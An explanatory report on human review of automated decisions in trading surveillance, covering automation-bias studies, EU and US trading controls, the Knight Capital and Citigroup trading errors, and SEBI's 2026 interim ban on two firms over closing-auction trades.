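The model's explanations change how reviewers feel about a decision much more reliably than they change the decision itself, so a firm may not be able to avoid these drawbacks by adding explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues gave fraud analysts the model's score, then added one of three common kinds of explanation, each listing the six features of the payment that had affected the score most. With an explanation, the analysts took longer and their decisions were no better, measured by the money the retailer would lose. But they felt sure of their decisions more often, up to 36% of the time compared with 24% with the score alone.

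The researchers then tried explanations built from irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The analysts noticed that these explanations were poor and reported less confidence, but they didn't refer more payments to a senior colleague, and their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations.

*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in lending, had a more encouraging result. Some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that these evaluators didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but chose better cases in which to disagree. They noticed when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

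The effect of an explanation also depends on the type of mistake. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested explanations of credit decisions on consumers. A list of the data the algorithm had used made it harder for them to spot wrong data but easier to challenge faulty logic. They judged the decisions as customers would, so professional reviewers might respond differently.

*Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile some of these results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. For example, "The client withdrew after the company's 10:00 announcement" helps an analyst check the answer if it links to the announcement and the order times, whereas "Cancellation speed contributed 31 points to the score" does not.

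Without the links, the same sentence could be worse than no explanation, because it sounds convincing and is slow to check. A firm should test an explanation on wrong recommendations as well as right ones before giving it to reviewers. Asking analysts whether they like it isn't enough, since Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts' confidence rose but their work did not improve.

### The objection that people can't do this job

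Some researchers think that remedies like these don't address the underlying problem. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies ask of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because a person is watching, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

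Green was writing about governments, but a broker can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 30 of a model's 40 wrong suspensions a month. If a manager approves the model expecting this, but reviewers catch only 16, the broker suspends 24 innocent clients a month instead of 10. Without the reviewers, the manager might never have approved the model.

Experiments give this objection a good deal of support. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how other people would do in a maths test. The students were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when a person could monitor it, but the monitoring made the decisions less accurate, which is very close to what Green describes.

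Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany. They followed a discriminatory AI system as readily as one designed to be fair, which suggests that experience doesn't necessarily help reviewers who haven't been told what kind of mistake to look for.

More willingness to disagree with the machine isn't always an improvement, because people can also reject advice that is right. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using a system, and a trader at Citigroup overrode warnings that should have stopped a mistaken order.

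Oversight has also sometimes worked. The Parliament Magazine points to child-welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and to drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of real recruiting data, found that recruiters who worked with AI recommendations contacted a more balanced mix of men and women (a balance score of 0.854) than recruiters who searched by themselves (0.813). In the lending results, too, officers added value where they knew something that the model didn't.

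These successes show that people can sometimes do the job, but they don't address Green's complaint that institutions assume success without checking. Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm, and then submit that evidence to public review. The article in The Parliament Magazine also calls for tests of human oversight, so both sides would reject a reviewer whose performance nobody has measured.

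Market-abuse rules require human analysis, so a broker can't respond to reviewers' deference by removing its analysts. A manager deciding whether to approve a model should instead estimate the harm it would do if reviewers caught none of its mistakes, then lower that estimate only for the share of mistakes that tests have shown they catch.

### Conditions for oversight to work

Faas and colleagues describe four conditions, proposed by Sterz and colleagues, that an overseer must meet to be effective. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to recognise a problem, which are close to the authority, evidence and competence that a surveillance reviewer needs. The overseer must also be in control of their own work, which an exhausted analyst may not be, and must want to do it properly. Paying analysts a bonus to close alerts fast weakens that motivation, even though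 their formal powers stay the same.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A broker that reports "analysts reviewed 100% of recommended closures" therefore hasn't yet shown that the reviews reduced harm.

The framework sets out three levels of effectiveness, each harder to reach than the last. At the first level, a person takes over when the system fails, for example when a model can't read order data from a new venue and analysts review that venue's alerts by hand. At the second, the person detects individual errors, such as the wrongly recommended closure at 10:04. At the third, the person corrects the system when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

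A firm should decide which level it needs before choosing remedies. Taking over from a failed model requires spare staff and up-to-date skills, so practice without the tool matters most. Detecting errors requires independent judgement, which is a reason to hide the score. To show it has reached the highest level, the firm must compare the model alone, the analysts alone and both together on the same cases. This is difficult, as Bono's table shows. The agent's verdict made analysts better at clearing harmless emails but worse at finding the malicious ones the agent had missed.

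Gaube and colleagues divide the causes of success and failure into human, technical and organisational factors. For the 10:04 alert, the analyst's skill is a human factor, the position of the score on the screen is a technical one, and the number of alerts per analyst is an organisational one. Training affects only the analyst's skill. The EU AI Act's provision on automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls vague, has a similar weakness, because an analyst who is fully aware of the bias can still have only four minutes to review an alert.

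The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and rests on expert judgement, and it acknowledges that nobody yet fully understands the conditions for effective oversight. It is more certain that oversight fails when people are given the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do so. If a broker can't give its reviewers those means, it should let the model do less, for example by having it still rank alerts but no longer recommend which ones to close.

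## Blocking orders and halting trading while the market is open

Reviewing a spoofing alert properly takes about twelve minutes, but a faulty trading program can send more than a thousand orders in a second. Software therefore makes most decisions to block an order or halt trading while the market is open. People set the limits beforehand, approve exceptions and decide when trading can resume.

Two European Commission regulations contain most of the European rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK keeps its own version of it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers trading venues.

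### Disorder and manipulation need different controls

Most of these controls exist to prevent disorderly trading, such as a flood of mistaken orders that pushes prices far from where they would otherwise be. To do this, software only has to measure the order. An order for 10 million shares from a client who usually trades 10,000 is dangerous whether the client mistyped it or wants to move the price.

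To prevent manipulation, someone has to judge why the client placed the order. Suppose a broker rejects any order above 50,000 shares, any order priced more than 5% from the market, and any messages beyond 100 a second. The spoofer in the earlier example would pass all three checks. The false orders for 40,000 shares could be two orders of 20,000 each, priced within three pence of the best bid, and the scheme takes about five messages a minute. The size limit would also block a pension fund's honest order for 60,000 shares.

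A size limit approved in advance can block orders without a person reviewing each one, but when a model blocks an order for suspected spoofing, a person needs to review that decision soon afterwards. The limits and the model should also run separately, so that the limits still work when the model fails.

### The controls from fastest to slowest

| Control | What triggers it | Who sets the trigger | Who can override it | Who restarts trading |
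|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an order leaves the firm | A price, value or size outside the limit | The firm | A designated person, after risk staff verify the order | Usually nobody, because only that order stops |
| Limit on messages or repeated trades | Too many messages, or an algorithm that has run too often | The venue and the firm | Depends on the venue's or firm's policy | For repeated trades, a designated member of the firm's staff |
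| Price band or trading halt | A price move beyond a set range | The venue | Venue staff, under a set procedure | The venue, under its own rules |
| Kill switch | A person's decision in an emergency | The firm or venue, in its policy on using the switch | Depends on that policy | The firm, plus the venue if it has suspended access |
| Cancellation of completed trades | A fault at the venue, or another error its policy covers | The venue | Members can dispute the decision | Nobody, because trading may never have stopped |

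The firm's own checks come first and include a price collar, which rejects orders priced too far from the market, and limits on an order's value and number of shares. The software must also block orders in products the trader has no permission to trade. Venues then run similar price and size checks when the order arrives.

A firm can override its checks to send a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade, and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk staff have to verify the order, and a designated person has to authorise it. Venues can make similar exceptions when a member asks.

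Each venue limits how many orders a member firm can send per second, to protect itself from a flood of orders, but it doesn't have to publish the limit. The firm must also count how often each algorithmic strategy runs, and its system must shut down after a set number of repeated trades. For example, if a strategy that normally trades 40 times an hour has a limit of 100 and a fault makes it trade ten times a second, the system shuts down after ten seconds. It stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

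A price band stops trades outside a set range, and a halt stops trading altogether for a time. If a share trades at £10.00 and the band is 10%, nobody can trade it below £9.00 or above £11.00. The venue regulation requires automatic mechanisms like these throughout trading hours. According to CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator, venues choose the settings and report them to their national regulator, which passes them to ESMA.

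News can make a price band out of date. If a company receives a takeover offer at £12.50, £11.00 is no longer a sensible maximum price. Venues must therefore have a procedure for staff to override the settings manually. The article on halts doesn't specify who must approve a restart, so the venue has to decide that in its own rules in advance.

Every firm covered by the regulation must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on any or all venues. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping the others. A venue can cancel a member's orders if the member can't delete them itself and asks the venue to, if the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or if the venue or regulator has suspended the member.

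Cancelling open orders isn't enough if a program keeps sending new ones, so the firm also needs a way to shut the program down. Even then, the firm still holds the positions from its earlier trades and can lose money on them if prices move.

Cancelling completed trades is slowest because it affects people who did nothing wrong. Suppose an investor buys 1,000 shares at £9.00 during a mistaken price drop and resells them at £9.80, for a profit of £800. If the venue cancels only the purchase, the investor has sold shares they don't own. Buying replacements at £10.00 turns the profit into a £200 loss. Venues must be able to cancel trades after certain faults in their own systems, and must publish a cancellation policy that covers timing, procedures and disputes.

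### Five seconds for disorder, a day for manipulation

The European rules set a five-second limit for alerts about disorderly trading. Article 16 of the firm regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and the venue regulation sets the same limit for venues' own real-time monitoring.

Article 13 gives firms much longer to detect manipulation. Their surveillance systems must be able to produce usable alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if the process includes manual work. A spoofer who makes £48,000 a day could therefore trade for one or two full days before the law requires an alert. The broker's system in the example flags the spoofer at 10:04, much earlier than Article 13 requires.

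Even an alert after five seconds would come too late to stop the first round of spoofing, but an automatic block could prevent the next round, nearly a minute later.

Neither regulation sets a time limit for the person who receives the alert. A firm's staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must be able to take remedial action as soon as possible. A firm could therefore produce every alert in four seconds and still take an hour to act on it.

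These time limits come from the regulations as published, but the rules around them are still changing, so anyone designing these controls needs to work from the current text. The FCA last updated its Handbook copy of the European Commission's chapter on firms' controls on 23 October 2025. In 2024, the EU revised its main regulation on trading, and ESMA's technical work on that revision refers to the venue regulation.

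In the US, the main rule for brokers is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced it for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give clients that access. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to stop mistaken orders, duplicates, and orders that exceed set credit or capital limits. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

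### Knight Capital: 97 emails and 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight, unrelated to manipulation, sent millions of mistaken orders to the market. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

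Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The eighth server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code split each customer order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the old code, so when the new orders activated the old code, the server kept sending orders.

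Between about 8:01 am and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the old code. These were the first warnings, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. It lost more than $460 million.

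Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building when the market opened. It was in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so whoever was watching had to know it already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

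Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

Knight had people watching but no checkpoint, because nobody was responsible for the emails and the staff looking for the fault had no clear instruction to stop trading first. A rule such as "disconnect if an account exceeds ten times its limit, then investigate" would have let them stop trading before they understood the cause.

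The annual certification didn't help either. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and the chief executive hadn't noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar mistake.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

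### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

At Citigroup's London trading business, the person at the checkpoint didn't stop a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA, the trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

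The trader checked the total, but a price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and showed −58,000,000 in the field the trader looked at. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader had already seen the expected number.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18. The trader could override every soft warning (one that a trader may dismiss) without scrolling down. One soft warning concerned the basket's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system couldn't find the total. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, this message was at the bottom of the list. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, among the 711. They stopped $248 billion of the basket.

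A second pop-up then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

A trading algorithm received $189 billion of these orders and began selling them in small pieces. Other automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, but 42 orders could still trade. By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

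People were also supposed to monitor the orders. The desk responsible was on scheduled leave and had handed its work to another desk, which normally watched clients' orders. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the monitoring screen. The covering desk phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling, but didn't escalate the alerts.

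A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake at 09:07 while checking the firm's positions, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders.

### Limits that one person can't override

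At Citigroup, the trader who made the mistake could dismiss most of the warnings about it. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had no similar limit until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the mistake.

A hard limit also has to be low enough to catch mistakes. London did have one for individual orders, but at $2 billion it let most of the basket's orders through. Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. Even a $4 billion basket limit would miss smaller mistakes, such as one extra zero, which would have made the basket worth $580 million.

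A lower limit blocks more legitimate trades, but this may add little work if a second person can approve them quickly. Suppose a desk sends 2,000 baskets a year and 20 of them are worth more than $500 million. If each approval takes three minutes, a $500 million limit would take one hour of the approver's time a year.

Firms also need to stop traders from setting their own limits. The PRA found that traders in another part of Citigroup's business changed a maximum-value limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, or about 70 times a month, without the approval that the bank's policy required.

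Another Citigroup control was supposed to suspend trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistake more than two years later. A temporary change to a limit should expire on a set date unless someone approves it again.

### Warnings that people can read

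Reading all 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes. No trader will do that before each order, so traders mainly learned to click past the list. A better warning would have been one line comparing the basket's total value with the desk's usual total.

The second pop-up suggests that a short warning may not be enough. It showed one clear total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still accepted it. People who have just entered an order expect it to be right, and this trader had already seen the "correct" number once.

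The firm could instead ask the trader to retype the intended value of the basket, and have the software compare it with the calculated value. The software would block a $444 billion basket if the trader typed $58 million, even if the trader wasn't paying attention. If the software can't calculate the total, as happened at Citigroup, it should block the order until someone finds the missing price, rather than show another warning that the trader can dismiss.

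Knight had a similar problem. Its 97 emails were few enough to read, but they looked like routine system messages. A useful warning has to reach a named person who knows what it means and what to do next.

### Staff who are present and can stop trading

One objection to intraday alerts is that they are of little use if nobody is there to act on them. Citigroup's 284 alerts appeared almost immediately but had no effect. A firm might decide to spend its money on hard limits instead.

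Hard limits should come first because they work even when nobody is watching. But 42 of Citigroup's orders passed every automatic control and kept executing until a person cancelled them. The algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute, so if the covering desk had stopped it after two minutes, Citigroup would have sold roughly $200 million instead of $1.4 billion.

The European rules therefore require staff as well as alerts. Under the regulation for firms, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. The risk staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Regulators and venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact procedures.

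Staffing a monitoring desk throughout trading hours takes more people than the desk has seats. The London stock market is open for 8.5 hours a day on about 250 days a year, or 2,125 hours. An analyst who works seven hours a day for 220 days covers 1,540 of those hours, so one seat needs about 1.4 people. Two seats, which allow an analyst to take a break or get a second opinion, need nearly three. Citigroup's monitoring desk was understaffed, and one job had been vacant for a year despite the bank's attempts to fill it.

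The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money. According to Finance Magnates' *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms' Risk Controls Under the Microscope*, some of the ten firms had backlogs of alerts and overstretched compliance staff. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* adds that it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for a control. When responsibility is unclear, two people may see the same alert and each assume that the other will act.

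The person on duty should also have the authority to stop an algorithm without first finding its trader or a senior manager. The firm can support this by writing down when to stop an algorithm and by not punishing anyone who stops one that turns out to be working properly. An unnecessary stop may make the firm miss some trades, but Knight lost an average of more than $10 million per minute while its system kept running.

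The firm also needs a plan for an alert that nobody answers. The software could pause one of the firm's own algorithms if nobody responds within a minute. This differs from the earlier advice to release a client's account when two people fail to respond, because the firm bears most of the cost of pausing its own algorithm and so has a good reason to keep someone at the desk. The pause still needs careful design, because the regulation requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing further disorder. For example, if the algorithm has bought shares but not yet sold the matching futures, someone has to manage that position.

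### A human decision before restart

Stopping a program can be automatic because a short pause usually does limited harm, but restarting it without finding the cause can repeat the problem. The regulation requires a person to turn a system back on after it reaches its limit on repeated trades, and a firm could sensibly apply the same rule to its kill switch and other automatic stops.

The person who approves the restart should know what caused the stop, what the firm now owns or owes, and whether anyone has tested the fix. Knight's staff changed seven working servers that were still connected to the market. If the staff had disconnected them first, they could have tested the change without sending more orders.

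A smaller incident at Citigroup in May 2018 involved a similar mistake. A client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and sent those to the exchange. The first, for 2 million shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction. The desk noticed only after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

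In this case, the automatic limit had worked, and a person had decided to resubmit the order. But the trader hadn't told the desk about the pair of orders, and the monitoring system didn't link them. The screen for approving a restart should therefore show why the software stopped an order and which other orders belong with it.

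## Suspending accounts and banning traders after a machine's alert

Blocking an order prevents one trade, but a suspension or ban can stop all of a firm's trading for days or years. Whoever decides on a suspension or ban also has more time, so they can usually give reasons and hear the other side. A recent case in India shows how far a regulator did both when it acted quickly.

On 19 August 2026, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) banned two firms from its markets over trading six days earlier. The firms were Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of the American bank JPMorgan, and Mansi Share and Stock Broking, a broker in Mumbai. SEBI's allegations, described below, are preliminary and open to the firms' replies, according to Mondaq's *SEBI Impounds ₹ 3.67 CR From Two Entities For Alleged Manipulative Trades*. The full 46-page order is in the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of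 India's *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026).

### Ten minutes of trading on 13 August

India had introduced a closing auction on 3 August. Ordinary trading in the shares it covers stops at 15:15. From 15:20 until about 15:30, traders enter orders for an auction in which everyone trades at the same price, which becomes the closing price. While the orders come in, the exchange shows the price the auction would produce if it ended at that moment.

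The Sensex, an index of 30 large companies, takes its closing value from these auctions. Options on the Sensex pay out according to that value, and one set expired on 13 August. Someone who held the right options could therefore make a lot of money by moving the auction price slightly.

SEBI's order describes three jumps in the indicative index, each of which coincided with a set of buy orders from Copthall.

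| Time | Rise in the index | Copthall's orders (rupees) | Copthall's share of buy orders by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:20:41 to 15:20:43 | 362 points | 666 million | 99.9% |
| 15:24:08 to 15:24:20 | 133 points | 1.27 billion | 96% |
| 15:25:49 to 15:26:17 | 405 points | 981 million | 85% |

Each set covered all 30 companies. Copthall bid about 3% above the reference price, the most the auction allows, while nearly all other buyers bid less than 2% above it. Copthall cancelled the third set after seven seconds. Most of the first two sets traded, and Copthall's purchases made up 87% by value of the Sensex shares bought in the auction.

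Copthall had also bought call options (which gain value when the index rises) and sold put options (which gain value when it falls). Together, these positions earned it 123,400 rupees for each point the index rose. The Sensex closed at 78,080. SEBI estimated that it would have closed at 77,840 if it had moved in line with the Nifty, another Indian share index. At 123,400 rupees per point, the 240-point difference gives an alleged gain of 29.6 million rupees.

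Mansi is accused of pushing the index down instead. Between 15:21 and 15:25 it placed orders to sell 1.265 million shares in eight of the companies, more than half of them at about 2.5% below the reference price. While those orders held the index down, Mansi sold its put options. It then cancelled all the orders within about three seconds, and the indicative index jumped 233 points. SEBI put Mansi's gain at 7.2 million rupees.

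Mansi's alleged pattern looks like spoofing. Copthall's is closer to marking the close, because it bought most of the shares it bid for. SEBI doesn't allege that the two firms worked together.

### Explanations that SEBI had little time to test

JPMorgan declined to comment to NDTV. Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026) cites unnamed people who said Copthall was likely to call the issue technical, not manipulative, and to ask SEBI for clarification instead of appealing for now. The article doesn't explain what the technical breach would be.

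There is a possible innocent explanation, although nothing public shows that it is the true one. Copthall may have wanted to keep its exposure to the Sensex after the options expired, which it could do by buying the shares in the auction that set the options' final value. Because everyone in the auction pays the same price, bidding at the 3% limit would make the order more likely to trade without committing Copthall to pay more than other buyers.

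The order finds no economic reason for bids at that level and doesn't discuss this one. It also records that Copthall bought shares worth 10.3 billion rupees on India's other main exchange that day, but doesn't address whether those purchases were part of the same plan.

The seven-second cancellation is harder to explain innocently, because a buyer who wanted the shares would have left the orders in place. An investigator could test the explanation by comparing Copthall's purchases with its options, which covered shares worth about 9.6 billion rupees. The instructions Copthall's traders received before 15:20 would be even better evidence.

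The auction was also only ten days old. Outlook Business reports that less than 1% of the day's share trading took place in it, so even fairly small orders could move the index. In the auction's first few seconds on 13 August, the indicative index fell 451 points, a larger move than any of the three jumps. SEBI said it was still examining that fall.

Cancelling nearly all its sell orders doesn't set Mansi apart either. Four others among the ten participants SEBI lists as cancelling the most sell orders also cancelled all or almost all of theirs. Mansi's orders were larger, and it held options that gained from them. But SEBI's order doesn't give the other four participants' prices or options, so a reader can't tell whether they would have passed the same test.

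A second reviewer should have questioned Mansi's alleged gain. SEBI counted the full 7.2 million rupees Mansi received for selling its puts, because they would have been worthless when the Sensex closed at 78,080. But when SEBI calculated Copthall's gain, it treated 78,080 as artificial and 77,840 as fair. At 77,840, Mansi's 75,460 puts with a strike price of 77,900 would have paid 60 rupees each, and its 32,000 puts with a strike price of 78,000 would have paid 160 each. The total would have been 9.6 million rupees, more than Mansi got by selling them.

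Mansi may still have sold its puts for more than it could have without its own sell orders in the auction. But its gain would then be the difference between those two prices, which the order doesn't estimate.

SEBI will need stronger evidence to win the case than it needed for the ban. Lawyers told Outlook Business that SEBI must show that the firms timed their orders to move the index, and must rule out a credible business reason for those orders. They cited a May 2026 Supreme Court ruling that overturned SEBI's fraud findings against Reliance Industries. One lawyer said the ruling requires SEBI to meet a higher standard of proof when its evidence of manipulation is circumstantial.

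### What is known about AI's part

The order never mentions AI. It says that SEBI's surveillance had monitored the auction every day and noted abnormal spikes on 13 August.

The claim that AI was involved comes from a single unnamed person, who told Chakraborty and Bhatia of Bloomberg that an alert from AI and machine-learning tools was "among the factors" behind the case. SEBI didn't respond to their request for comment.

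Even if that is right, a model might only have detected that the index rose 362 points in two seconds, which a fixed threshold would also have caught. Or it might have identified Copthall and Mansi by linking their share orders to their options. In that case, the officials who reviewed the output would also have needed to ask which other traders the model had missed.

Chakraborty and Bhatia describe a wider programme at SEBI, which has used an in-house AI tool called Sudarshan since 2021, although the language models in early versions made things up. SEBI's analysts use AI to search share volumes, derivative positions and the identifiers of trading algorithms for anything unusual. They also match stock tips on social media against trading, but a manipulator could use fake accounts to feed the models misleading posts.

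SEBI reportedly requires officials to review its AI systems' output and adjust it so that decisions follow the rules and can withstand a legal challenge. No public figures show how long these reviews take or how often officials reject an alert.

The order gives Copthall and Mansi some protection against a model's mistake. It sets out the trading orders, prices, times and option positions, so the firms can dispute the case without knowing anything about the software. They couldn't do that if the order were based on a manipulation score.

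### Where a person could have stopped the case

| Step | Date | Who could stop or narrow the case | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13 August | Surveillance staff | They sent it for detailed examination |
| Examination | 13 to 19 August | SEBI's investigators | They analysed orders, trades and options |
| Questions to the firms | Before 19 August | SEBI's investigators | The order doesn't record any |
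| Interim order | 19 August | Kamlesh Varshney, a SEBI board member | He signed the ban |
| Reply and hearing | 21 days from receipt to reply | SEBI | The firms could ask for a hearing |
| Confirmatory order | Expected soon, as of 9 September | SEBI | It can keep or change the restrictions |
| Appeal | After the interim order | Securities Appellate Tribunal | Copthall was unlikely to appeal for now |
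| Final order | After the full investigation | SEBI | The investigation continues |

Varshney's signature was the main checkpoint before the ban. He gave written reasons and could have refused or chosen a milder measure. But the order doesn't show whether he changed the draft or how long he spent on it, so the order alone can't establish that he tested the case independently.

At most four working days passed between the trading and the order. In *Sebi's swift action against JPMorgan unit seen as warning to traders*, Shetty and Chakraborty quote a former SEBI board member who called the speed "unprecedented". They attribute it partly to the auction's design, which lets investigators concentrate on ten minutes of orders. Four days was enough to reconstruct who had sent which order. It was probably also enough to ask each firm for an explanation, but not to check a complicated one.

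SEBI argued that it had to act urgently because both firms held options that expired on 20 August, the day after the order, so the alleged manipulation could have happened again. It also wanted to stop the alleged gains from disappearing. A lawyer told Outlook Business that to act without a hearing, SEBI must show that the market faced a serious threat, that the urgency was real, and that a warning would have defeated the purpose.

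SEBI had a narrower measure available for each risk. Banning the firms from the closing auction would have dealt with the risk on 20 August, and freezing 37 million rupees would have protected the money. SEBI did both, but it also banned the firms from the whole market until they deposited the money. The wider ban may have given some protection, since a trader can also move share prices before the auction. It also pressured the firms to pay. SEBI could have imposed the auction ban and the freeze on 19 August, then given the firms two days to explain themselves before deciding on the rest.

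The order did limit some of the harm. Mansi's ban covered only trading with its own money, so its clients could keep trading. Both firms could close positions they already held.

By 9 September the firms had deposited the money and SEBI had lifted the trading ban, according to a source cited in *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges* (Kochuveedan, 2026). If the firms received the order on the day SEBI issued it, their 21 days to reply also ended on 9 September. The market-wide ban could therefore begin and end before SEBI had to consider a reply from either firm. Under the order, the separate ban on taking part in the closing auction doesn't end with the deposit, so it continues unless SEBI has since lifted it.

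SEBI's next review may not examine the evidence afresh. Mint's *Sebi bars Rajesh Mehta from trading in Rajesh Exports* reports that when SEBI confirmed a June interim order in an unrelated accounting case in October, it said it had considered only whether the company had rebutted the initial concerns. If SEBI takes the same approach here, Copthall and Mansi will have to rebut concerns that it formed in six days without hearing from them.

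Final orders can also clear the accused. In September, Varshney himself dropped fraud allegations against the businessman Vinod Adani and 11 others because investigators hadn't proved that Adani controlled two offshore funds, according to ETV Bharat's *Sebi Drops Adani-Linked Shareholding Case Against Vinod Adani* (2026). SEBI's final stage can therefore catch unproven allegations, but a wrongly banned trader needs someone to test the evidence much earlier.

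### A slower case in India and a faster plan in South Korea

SEBI took much longer to act against Jane Street, an American trading firm. It had been investigating for more than a year when it accused the firm in July 2025 of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares, Shetty and Chakraborty report. It barred Jane Street from the market and ordered it to hand over billions of rupees. As with Copthall, SEBI lifted the ban once the firm had deposited the money. Jane Street denies the allegations and is seeking access to more documents in its appeal.

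A year gives investigators time to compare many trading days and ask the firm about its strategy, but it also gives a real manipulator time to continue. The extra time didn't settle whether Jane Street had seen enough of the evidence to defend itself, because a regulator could disclose all of its evidence or withhold part of it whether it took six days or a year.

South Korea is considering freezing cryptocurrency accounts even earlier, before any formal legal action. In January, its Financial Services Commission (FSC) was reviewing a "payment suspension" that would let the authorities freeze an account once they detected suspicious trading, according to BrokersView's *South Korea Considers Preemptive Account Freezes to Combat Digital Asset Market Misconduct* (2026). Korean law already allows this for shares, and in one case the authorities froze 75 accounts.

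For crypto, seizing unlawful gains currently requires a prosecutor's investigation and a court warrant, according to an account of an FSC meeting published on the website of MEXC, a crypto exchange. The FSC is concerned that the money may be gone by the time the court acts. But the warrant also requires someone outside the regulator to examine the evidence. If a freeze comes before the warrant, the regulator needs another independent check soon afterwards.

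The proposal matters more as detection becomes automatic. Lee reports in *FSS* that the country's Financial Supervisory Service, which analyses crypto trading with a system called VISTA, plans to introduce AI-based monitoring. Faster alerts would lead to faster freezes only if the law let someone act on them. In May, the National Assembly was still discussing the broader law on digital assets, and Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) also describes it as a proposal.

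Korea has gone further on fraud. The Financial Services Commission says on its website that a revised law will require crypto exchanges to freeze accounts they suspect of involvement in phone scams, and that the exchanges will join an AI-based platform for sharing information about such scams. The evidence for freezing these accounts may be clearer than anything an exchange has when it suspects manipulation, because a phone scam usually has a victim who can confirm that the money was stolen. A spoofing alert may concern trading that nobody has complained about and that could have an innocent purpose.

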